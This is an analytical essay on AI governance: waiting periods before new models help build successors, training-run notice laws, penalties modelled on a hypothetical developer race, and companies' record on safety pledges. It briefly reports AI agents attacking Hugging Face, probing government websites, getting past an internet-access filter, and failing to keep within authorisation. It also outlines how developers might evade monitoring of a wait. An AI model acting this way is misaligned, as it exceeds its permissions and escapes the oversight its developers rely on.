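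How much this matters depends on how far a finished model speeds up work on the next one. The best evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Tech Trenches adds that METR's range is 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR attributes around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI.

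If the pace doubled and AI supplied four-fifths of the increase, research without AI help would now run at 1.2 times the old pace instead of twice. AI's contribution would be large, but it would come mostly from models that assist human researchers rather than work alone. The estimate covers one company, and METR found the evidence from staff very hard to interpret. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't judge the figure.

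A developer may never plan to release its most capable model. In a statement that Nolan quotes, OpenAI called the unreleased model in the attack on Hugging Face an "internal-only research prototype". After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access.

Developers can also stage internal use. Anthropic has delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. But a competitor could not have observed the original plan or the delay.

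### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei addressed this gap on 30 November in the second part of his pacing essay, which is about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models. He describes it as a spectrum. At one end, companies have used models for years to write data-filtering code and speed up calculations on their chips. At the other, a model would build its successor, and that successor would build another, without human intervention or understanding. Amodei believes AI can't yet do this but may be able to soon, and that no company should let it.

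Amodei would separate the two with a legal waiting period. For the first 60 to 90 days after a developer finished a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, nobody could use it to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified government agency could extend the period substantially. Diario TI notes that safety work would be exempt. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which slows a chain reaction without stopping it. The delay would give people time to study the new model before using it to help design another.

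The proposal resembles the AI Futures Project's rule on older models, with a wait of two or three months instead of nine. It differs from the checkpoints Amodei suggested in September, which NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes as capability thresholds at which a developer would have to show specific safety properties before going further. A waiting period ends on a fixed date even if the researchers have learned nothing, unless the agency extends it. Amodei also wants thresholds, as a separate principle, but Diario TI points out that the essay proposes no values for them. Tech Trenches found no bill, sponsor or committee behind the speed limit.

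Anthropic is trying a shorter version, which it announced together with a delay to its next training run. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research to make future models more capable. During that time, Anthropic may use models it has cleared for internal use to work on security and safety, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Amodei calls the rule an experiment. He says that Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and that even a short one prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor, Reuters reports.

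In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds this hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI beyond human control and that nothing progresses during each wait. Six 14-day waits would then delay that point by 84 days. By the same arithmetic, the legal version would delay it by 360 to 540 days. Häggström also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait without guarantees that OpenAI and others will do the same. In his view, a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do.

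Even 84 days may be too high, because researchers keep working with the previous model during the wait. Suppose the wait lasts T days and research goes k times as fast with Heron as with its predecessor. During the wait, Northgate's researchers do work that would have taken them T/k days with Heron, so the wait sets them back T × (1 − 1/k) days. If three successive models had contributed equally to doubling the pace of research, each would have made it about a quarter faster. The table compares that case with a much stronger model.

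| Northgate's wait after day 205 | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron may first help build its successor | Day 219 | Day 265 | Day 295 |
| Head start over general release | 76 days | 30 days | None |
| Delay if Heron makes research a quarter faster | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| Delay if Heron makes research four times as fast | 11 days | 45 days | 68 days |
| Most new generations possible in a year | 26 | 6 | 4 |

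With the modest speed-up, Anthropic's rule delays a developer by about three days per model, and the developer might have spent those days on testing anyway. The bottom row assumes that everything except the wait takes no time. This is unrealistic now, but it shows the rule's purpose, which is to slow development mainly when it becomes very fast. If AI could one day build its successor in hours, a 90-day wait would still limit a company to four generations a year.

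Because developers would wait separately, the rule would preserve a leader's lead and give a laggard a reason to cheat, so it needs verification.

### Could anyone check the wait?

An inspector would first have to know when the wait began. Anthropic counts from the end of training, but pre-training gives Northgate a usable version of Heron on day 145, 60 days before post-training ends. If the rule covers only finished models, Northgate could immediately use that version to help develop the successor. It could also keep training Heron indefinitely so that the wait never began. A law could prevent both by banning research use of any checkpoint above the capability threshold until the wait ended. Someone would then have to define "significantly greater" capability, or a developer could advance in many steps, each too small to count.

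Confirming how a developer used its model is harder than confirming that the model exists. In principle, the machines that run the model can provide the evidence, because a model runs only on machines that hold its parameters, and those machines can record every job. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic now requires tightly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. If Northgate kept Heron on one such cluster and admitted only named safety staff, an embedded evaluator could compare the access list with the job log. Tech Trenches objects that the essay does not commit anyone to check the 14 days, log the jobs that use the model or publish that log.

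A longer wait is easier to police. Suppose that inspectors visit monthly, that each visit has a 50% chance of catching a violation, and that Northgate breaks the rule throughout the wait. Inspectors would catch Northgate about 88% of the time during a 90-day wait and 75% during a 60-day wait. A 14-day wait falls between two visits more often than not, so the chance of detection drops to 23%, well below the 50% required under Northgate's payoffs earlier. Resident evaluators or secure logs would raise that chance, because an evaluator could then find the violation after the wait had ended. That discovery would come too late to prevent the research, but a penalty could still deter it.

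The exemption for safety work would cause the most arguments. An evaluator who read a random sample of Heron's jobs might see a violation without recognising it. A team could ask Heron to write difficult test questions for a safety study and later use the same questions to train the next model. The team could also train an older model on Heron's answers, then use the older model for research that Heron is barred from doing. The law would also have to cover Heron's outputs and any model trained on them. Staff would also learn from watching a better model solve problems, which logs would not record.

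Outside users create another gap because Anthropic's rule binds only Anthropic. If it released a new model on day 10, a competitor could use the model as a customer to speed up its own research while Anthropic's capability researchers waited. The legal version would need to bind customers as well, or keep the model away from other frontier developers until the waiting period ended.

These checks all depend on evaluators who can see what employees see. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, believes that Anthropic and OpenAI have admitted evaluators in good faith but have not given them the full employee-like access they promised, because the companies have trade secrets to protect. An evaluator who can see only summaries might confirm that a 14-day rule exists without knowing whether anyone followed it. To rely on Northgate's promise and wait 90 days, Southmere would need the evaluator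 to read Heron's complete job log and confirm that it contained no capability research.

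## Which rules already require notice, and what follows a breach?

Among the main European and US rules, only the EU's AI Act can require a developer to give notice of a training run before it starts. That notice goes to the European Commission, not to competitors. US state laws mostly require reports at release, and the federal arrangements are voluntary.

The table is current as of December 2026. It includes three instruments that are not in force: a revoked 2023 executive order; New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027; and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives.

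| Instrument | Trigger | When notice is due | Who receives it | What rivals learn | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the trigger | European Commission | That the model exists, once the Commission lists it | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal from the EU market |
| Executive Order 14110 and the draft Commerce Department rule (revoked) | 10²⁶ FLOP | Quarterly, for runs planned in the next six months | Commerce Department | Nothing | $10,000, a year in prison, or both |
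| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | At release; about every three months for risks from internal use | The public; a state office for internal use | The published report | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10²⁶ FLOP | At release | The public and a state office | The published report | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Voluntary federal testing | The developer's consent | Before release | Federal testers | Nothing by right | None |
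| White House accord | The developer's signature | No notice required | Nobody | Nothing by right | None |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10²⁶ FLOP | At release | The public | The published report | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order |

China's 2023 rules on generative AI also apply late in a model's development. A company must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm before it offers a chatbot to the public.

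### Europe's two-week rule

Article 52 of the AI Act gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission once a general-purpose model meets the compute threshold, or once the developer knows that it will. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, developers should estimate the total training compute to within about 30% before the large pre-training run begins. The total includes compute used for post-training and for generating synthetic training data.

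Heron would use fifty times the threshold. If Northgate made its estimate on day −30, its notice would be due by day −16. If it put off the estimate until day 0, the notice would be due on day 14, when a developer with a million chips would be within hours of finishing the same run.

The notice can be short, because the developer only has to show that the model meets the threshold. It need not name the site, the number of chips or the checkpoint dates, the details an inspector would most want. The Commission keeps a public list of models it classes as posing systemic risk, but it must protect trade secrets, and the Act sets no deadline for adding a new model.

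The duty also covers only companies that put models on the EU market. A developer that kept its best model for internal research could argue that it did not have to give notice, even though such a model might matter most in a race.

Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could fine these developers from August 2026. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal, which may be the stronger threat. If a fifth of Northgate's revenue came from the EU, losing that market for 55 days would cost it revenue equal to the maximum fine.

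### The American rule that never took effect

The United States nearly created a registry of training runs. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report ongoing and planned training above 10²⁶ FLOP, the security around it, and the results of safety tests. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed collecting this information every quarter, covering anything planned for the following six months. A run planned early enough would therefore have appeared in a report at least three months before it began.

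The order also required owners of large computing clusters to report each cluster's location and total computing power. The threshold was a peak of 10²⁰ operations a second, almost exactly the capacity of Northgate's 100,000 chips. Officials could have compared the list of sites with the list of runs, which would have helped them find undeclared runs, the main weakness of registries.

The penalties were slight, because the order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which punishes wilful refusal to report with a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the marketing news site PPC Land, and the Commerce Department never finished its rule. The order had lasted less than fifteen months. A foreign government asked to slow its own developers in exchange for American notices would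 have reason to want something harder to cancel, such as a statute or a treaty.

### State laws that act at release

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish a report on a new frontier model before or when they deploy it. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish their safety procedures and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

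Those summaries are the only part of the law that covers activity inside the company before release. Northgate's staff start using Heron on day 205, and its first customers get the model on day 265. California could receive a summary between those dates or shortly afterwards, depending on the schedule. But the summary would describe risks rather than the progress of a training run, and the state would keep it confidential.

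New York's RAISE Act follows a similar pattern and adds a register of developers. Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026, and Amodei groups it with the other two as transparency legislation that Anthropic supported. The three laws can expose a company that publishes one safety procedure and follows another, but Southmere would not learn through them that Northgate has started a run.

The federal government may yet displace these state laws. A December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

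### Voluntary testing and the White House accord

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give a federal testing body access to major new models before and after release. That body is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The agreements let government experts look for dangerous capabilities, but a developer can leave without penalty.

The Trump administration extended this approach in June 2026 with an order creating a voluntary pre-release review of certain frontier models. Anthropic called the order "an important step", and OpenAI and Google reacted similarly, according to Fortune (2026). Their approval is weak evidence that the review would restrain them, since a company can welcome a voluntary review and decline it later. The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that summer had more force, but officials used export controls to bring it about.

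On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. It runs to a single page, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes, and commits each company to four layers of control:

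- technical controls that monitor models during both training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board

The first layer does extend to training, but no signatory has to tell the government or the other five when a run begins. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord also names no common auditor and no single testing method. If Northgate's and Southmere's auditors use different standards to approve their clients, neither company learns much about the other.

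White House officials met the six companies on 3 December to set dates. Each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December, then have minimum standards for its controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies will only "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the January deadline. They also agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and stressed the need for auditing standards, Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* reports. A shared standard would make the audits comparable. The announced dates include no deadline for an auditor's first findings, and the meeting added no penalty.

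### What Congress is considering

Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that, at the start of December, the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The bill includes a registry of developers rather than training runs.

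The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier developer as a company that "has trained, or initiated the training of" a model above the threshold. A newcomer's registration might therefore reveal that its first large run had begun. Northgate, already on the register, could start Heron without filing anything new. Its report on Heron would not be due until day 265, because the bill does not count internal use or access for outside evaluators as deployment.

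The bill would give the government much more power after something goes wrong. Very large developers would have to hire a licensed verification organisation and give it access to unredacted records at any time. If that organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend development, deployment or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90. The two orders could therefore stop work on Heron for up to 135 days before the Secretary needed a fresh finding.

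Defying such an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations would be crimes. The bill-tracking site PolicyRisk puts the maximum sentence at ten years. But an order requires evidence of imminent catastrophe, so the Secretary would have no grounds to act if Northgate secretly trained a model that merely put it ahead in the race.

The bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Trahan is rewriting it for the new Democratic majorities, possibly without Obernolte. The new version would let stricter state laws stand, whereas the July text would have blocked new state duties on the same subjects. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the new version would also add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. Those audits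 could cover part of the internal stage that existing rules miss, but Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

Senate negotiators have their own draft, which would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state laws, and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

Other bills would go further. The Sanders–Casar bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Personal liability could deter people whom a corporate fine would not, because an executive can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders. With a Republican president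 and a Democratic Congress, any of these bills would need bipartisan support or enough votes to override a veto.

### Proposals to approve runs, or forbid them

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) treats notice as the first step towards requiring permission. Developers would begin by notifying the government of planned frontier runs. Later they would have to submit a case that each run was acceptably safe, much as nuclear power plant operators do. Eventually a regulator might have to approve runs in advance, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Authorities should halt a run that breaks the rules, and both the developer and the data centre could face sanctions.

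Holding the data centre responsible gives a second company a reason to refuse an undeclared training run. Belfield would also make access to large numbers of advanced chips conditional on compliance.

He applies the same condition to states. An International AI Agency, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, would check whether each country properly regulated its own developers. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, countries without a certified system could not import advanced chips. With purely national rules, a government may protect a domestic developer that cheats, but if the whole country could lose its chip imports, its other companies would have a reason to object.

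The threat of a chip embargo is strongest against countries that cannot make the chips themselves. Belfield notes that many steps in the supply chain involve only one to three companies, fewer than for the nuclear goods under export control. An embargo would still need better enforcement than US chip export controls have had. Lau and colleagues recount that US officials spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, for suspected smuggling before the Commerce Department put it on a trade blacklist in November 2026. Belfield wrote while the first American step, Executive Order 14110, was still in force, and expected the institutions to take years or decades to build.

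Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who believe that superintelligence built with current methods would probably lead to human extinction, propose a much stricter agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have the United States and China lead a coalition with three tiers of rules:

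| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | Free |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval, and the authorities monitor it |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |

Heron would use 500 times the compute allowed by the upper limit. The agreement would also ban keeping more than 16 H100-type chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) together outside monitored buildings. At the speeds used earlier for Northgate's chips, 16 chips would take 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴. A hidden cluster just under the chip limit would therefore pose little danger by itself.

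The large data centres that stayed open to run existing models would be a greater concern. Northgate's 100,000 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours. Periodic visits would be useless against a violation that short, so Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuing physical access until tamper-resistant monitoring on the chips is ready. They would also restrict some AI research, because better algorithms could make even permitted runs dangerous. For countries that refuse to join, they suggest incentives first and economic sanctions if necessary.

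They concede that governments lack the political will for such an agreement, and that the United States would give up its technological lead under it. This makes the United States hard to recruit unless its government thinks the danger is very great, as the earlier analysis of the leader's choice about a common gate showed.

Anthropic's framework of June 2026 applies much later in a model's development. Amodei outlines mandatory third-party tests for models above a compute threshold, covering four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. Under this framework, Northgate could train Heron without giving notice and use it internally before anyone tested it. The law Amodei outlined in November would close much of that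 gap, because its risk assessments would begin with training and internal use.

### What does a violator lose?

A fine of 3% of annual turnover equals about 11 days of revenue for a firm of any size. Suppose Northgate has a turnover of $10 billion a year and its revenue doubles annually. A one-month lead would bring that growth forward by a month, so Northgate would earn about 5.9% more in each later month. Over a year, the extra revenue would be roughly $590 million, while the maximum EU fine would be $300 million.

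The fine is a stronger deterrent than these figures suggest, because Northgate would keep only part of the extra revenue as profit. If it kept less than half, a fine it was sure to receive would exceed a year's gain. If it expected a 50% chance of being fined, the fine would deter it only if it kept less than a quarter of the revenue.

The payoffs used earlier give a similar result. Restraint earns Northgate 10 units a month, or 120 a year, and cheating adds 6 a month. A fine of 3% of the yearly 120 takes 3.6 units, which Northgate gains from 18 days of cheating.

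Delay weakens a fine further. At a discount rate of r = 0.1 a month, a fine paid a year after the violation counts for 30% of its face value. At r = 0.3, it counts for less than 3%, because Northgate expects the race to end before the fine is due.

The percentage also produces larger fines for companies with other businesses, because worldwide turnover includes income from advertising, cloud services and everything else a company sells. A conglomerate with a turnover of $400 billion would risk a $12 billion fine for the same violation that would cost Northgate $300 million. The EU fine might therefore deter a technology giant more than a specialist AI developer whose whole business depends on the race.

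The next table assumes three months of undeclared training. If Northgate's 120 units a year correspond to its $10 billion turnover, the violation earns it an extra 18 units, or $1.5 billion. This conversion is rough because the units are meant to cover more than money, including safety.

| Penalty | Cost to Northgate | What Northgate keeps |
|---|---|---|
| One $1 million fine | $1 million, or less than an hour's revenue | The model and nearly all of the gain |
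| $1 million a day for 90 days | $90 million | The model and 94% of the gain |
| 3% of turnover | $300 million | The model and 80% of the gain |
| $10 million a day for 90 days | $900 million | The model and 40% of the gain |
| Three-month ban on release | Three months' sales of the model | Internal use |
| Three-month halt to training | Three months of progress, if rivals may continue | The model it has already trained |
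| Refusal of new chips | Little at first, more each year | All its present chips |
| Loss of half its chips | The next run takes 290 days instead of 145 | The model and the other half |
| Rivals resume racing | $500 million a month | Its head start |

A certain and immediate fine would have to reach 15% of turnover to cancel the gain. If Northgate had an even chance of escaping the fine, it would have to reach 30%. Daily fines can grow that large, particularly if a regulator counts several violations at once, but only if they continue until the developer complies.

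Blocking a release hurts a company that needs sales to pay for its next training run. It does much less harm to a state programme, or to a company whose investors care mainly about reaching superintelligence first.

Ordering a developer to stop training removes its lead only if the others are free to catch up. If everyone has agreed to pause, ordering Northgate to stop for three months only makes it follow the rule it broke, and it keeps the better model it trained. To remove the lead, the parties would have to make Northgate delete or lock away that model, or let Southmere train one of equal strength.

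Chips are a more promising target because a developer needs them to use its lead. Refusing to sell Northgate new ones would be too slow to matter during a 145-day run. An order to switch off the chips it already has would work at once, and inspectors could confirm compliance from the electricity meter. But only a government with authority over the site could give that order, and that government might be sponsoring the violation.

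Southmere can respond to cheating by racing again, without a court or regulator. It has good reason to do so while Northgate is still cheating, because with these payoffs it earns 4 units a month by racing and nothing by holding back alone. The threat is less believable once Northgate stops, since Southmere could then earn 10 units a month by restoring the agreement and might prefer to forgive. Northgate, expecting this, could cheat for a few months and then apologise. A large penalty that leaves the agreement in place would remove that option, because Northgate could return to cooperation only after losing what it had gained.

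Southmere also has to learn of the breach before it can respond. None of the rules in the first table requires the authority to tell the other developers promptly that a notice has arrived or is missing.

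## Have AI developers kept their promises about notice, testing and timing?

Few developers have ever promised to give notice of a training run before it starts, so there is no record of how often they keep such promises. The nearest evidence comes from four other promises: to publish a safety policy by an agreed date, to let outsiders test a model before release, to publish a safety report at release, and to delay training or release. Anyone can check whether a policy or a report exists, so the record is most complete for those two promises, although they would do the least to restrain a race. The record is less complete for the other two because only the testers and the developer know how much access the testers had, and a postponed training run may leave no trace outside the company.

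### Grading companies on what they publish

Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including promises to test models before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased models' parameters from theft, and report publicly on what their models could do. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments down into specific practices and looked for public evidence that each company followed them.

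The companies scored 53% on average, and OpenAI came first with 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model parameters, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero on that commitment, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

A zero meant that the researchers found no public evidence of the practice. A company may protect its models well but say little about how, because the details would help someone trying to steal them. Wang and colleagues conclude that companies should disclose how they meet each commitment, in a form that others can verify.

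The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, publishes the broader *AI Safety Index*. For the December 2025 edition, it left the grading to outside experts, who assessed eight developers on 35 indicators using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers received grades in the D range. These grades are not compliance rates, since a company can lose marks for something it never promised to do.

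Scores like these can show whether a company published what it said it would and whether it is becoming more or less open, but they can't reveal an undeclared training run or the day staff began using a new model. Northgate's score would not change if it published every procedure it had promised and then trained in secret for three months.

### Safety policies due by February 2025

The sixteen companies that made commitments in Seoul in May 2024 also agreed to publish a safety policy for their frontier models before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve of the twenty signatories as having published a policy by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. All the leading American developers are among the twelve, but Mistral, IBM and the Chinese developer Zhipu are not.

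The policies vary considerably in what they commit companies to. All twelve describe safeguards for deployment, and nine set out capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. Only eight state when the company would halt development, the commitment most relevant to a race. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, so a signatory could meet the Seoul deadline with a document that promised very little.

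xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, came close to doing so. It published an eight-page draft on 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened. The draft applied only to future models that xAI was not yet developing, and xAI promised a revised version within three months. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out in May that the date had passed without a new version or any acknowledgement on xAI's official channels. xAI published the final policy on 20 August, 102 days late.

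METR's count includes xAI's final version, but the total does not show the delay. The final version includes conditions for halting deployment but not development. It also describes thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize", so it would be difficult to accuse the company of breaking them.

Although xAI missed its deadline, naming a specific day was still of some use because an outside group with no access to the company could tell within hours that it was late. But nobody could impose a penalty, and xAI took another three months.

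### Testing before release

At the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government announced that leading developers had agreed to let governments help test new models before and after release. The written statement said that both governments and companies had a role in testing, but it did not specify any models, dates or level of access.

In April 2024, Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta had not given the UK's AI Safety Institute access to their forthcoming models, although Google DeepMind had allowed some testing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before deployment was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. It isn't clear that any company had broken a promise, because the statement did not rule out supporting government testing in principle while declining to hand over a particular model.

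Access then improved. Anthropic gave the institute access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June 2024, and British and American government testers examined OpenAI's o1 before its full release that December. But developers granted this access voluntarily and could still withdraw it. thezvi's *AI #190* lists the British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, as having regained access in October 2026, which implies that it had lost some.

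Private testers have a longer record. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before the model's release that month. According to METR's *Featured Research*, the group finished evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the day Anthropic launched it. METR almost certainly had access to Opus 5.5 before the launch to finish by then.

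In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also let METR look beyond their public models in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they used internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk that such agents might act against their developers' wishes. The companies removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

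Direct competitors admitted the same assessor, METR, in the same month, which is encouraging for proposals to inspect internal deployment. But METR could assess only what the companies agreed to show it, and it also relies on developers for model access and free usage, which Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all provided. Without a developer's goodwill, an evaluator would lose much of its ability to evaluate, so an agreement between rivals would need to guarantee access that no single company could withdraw.

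### A safety report that came after the model

Google had promised the White House that it would publish a report on the abilities and limitations of each significant new model. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model on 25 March 2025 and made it available to free users within days. It published the model card, a short document describing the model and its safety tests, on 16 April, 22 days after the first release.

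Tulsee Doshi, who led product development for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google considered the release experimental, had already done safety testing, and would publish the model card when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of violating its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping those commitments and that outside testers, including the UK institute, had checked the model.

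Google's defence depends on not counting a model as released while it is labelled experimental. Millions of people could already use the model at that stage, so the public was exposed to any risks it carried before being able to read about them. The following month, OpenAI relied on a different definition, releasing GPT-4.1 without a safety report on the grounds that the model was not at the frontier.

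Developers could make similar arguments about registration rules. Northgate might describe the first two weeks of Heron's training as an experiment and send its notice only when it decided to continue. A rule could prevent this by counting all the computation that contributed to the final model, whatever the developer called each part.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made one of the industry's strongest promises in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In December 2025, METR counted the policy among the eight that set conditions for halting development.

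Two months later, Anthropic rewrote the policy. Under the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, the company would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that stopping training while competitors went ahead would not have helped anyone.

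The prisoner's dilemma predicts Kaplan's argument. OpenAI had already written a similar exception into its policy in April 2025, allowing itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. But Anthropic's pledge was valuable to others only because it would have bound the company when keeping it was against its interests, and Anthropic withdrew it as competition intensified.

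Critics have treated the change as part of a pattern. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list of complaints from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. One is that Anthropic wrote a second, weaker policy, with no binding provisions on internal deployment, to satisfy California's law. Dario Amodei answered with a list of decisions in which the company had given up money or influence, including the delay to Mythos, its support for export controls, and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. The two lists are compatible, because Anthropic has often made such sacrifices by choice but has become less willing to commit to them in advance.

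Competitors can't plan around restraint that a company can choose not to exercise. A promise that depends on competitors' conduct could be more useful, because they would know what they would gain by slowing down. But Anthropic would need to know how far ahead it was to apply its own exception, and others would need to know this too to judge whether it had applied the exception honestly. Competitors could provide some of that information by exchanging training notices.

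### OpenAI's two pauses

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this form of post-training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The pause covered training meant to prepare OpenAI's latest models for deployment. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026). It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

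OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August, saying it had already stopped the work. It had not promised the pause beforehand. A rival that wanted to reciprocate would have learned of the pause late and had no way to confirm it.

A second pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces it to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any other use of them with tools such as web browsers. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the public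 release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

These were substantial measures for a company whose competitors were still working. At the end of September, the second pause had no end date, and OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It is unclear whether it has resumed since. The condition for resuming may be sensible for safety, because nobody can know in advance how long a repair will take. But it is a weak signal to competitors, because only OpenAI can say when it is confident enough.

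OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and its Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon followed later that month. By mid-October, Meta had released Muse Wonder, according to thezvi's *AI #190*.

None of these companies had agreed to stop when OpenAI did, so none was defecting. Their releases are also poor evidence of how they responded to the pause, since they must have trained most of these models before it began. The training runs they had under way in October would be better evidence, but no public register records them.

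### Anthropic's delay

Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would wait at least six weeks, until January, to start its next pre-training run. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay. The delay had let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, who found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Reuters. The company is also setting up new computing systems to protect its models from theft, Scripps News reports.

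WPXI reports that Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another or six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. By that measure, Anthropic gave up between an eighth and a quarter of a typical lead over China.

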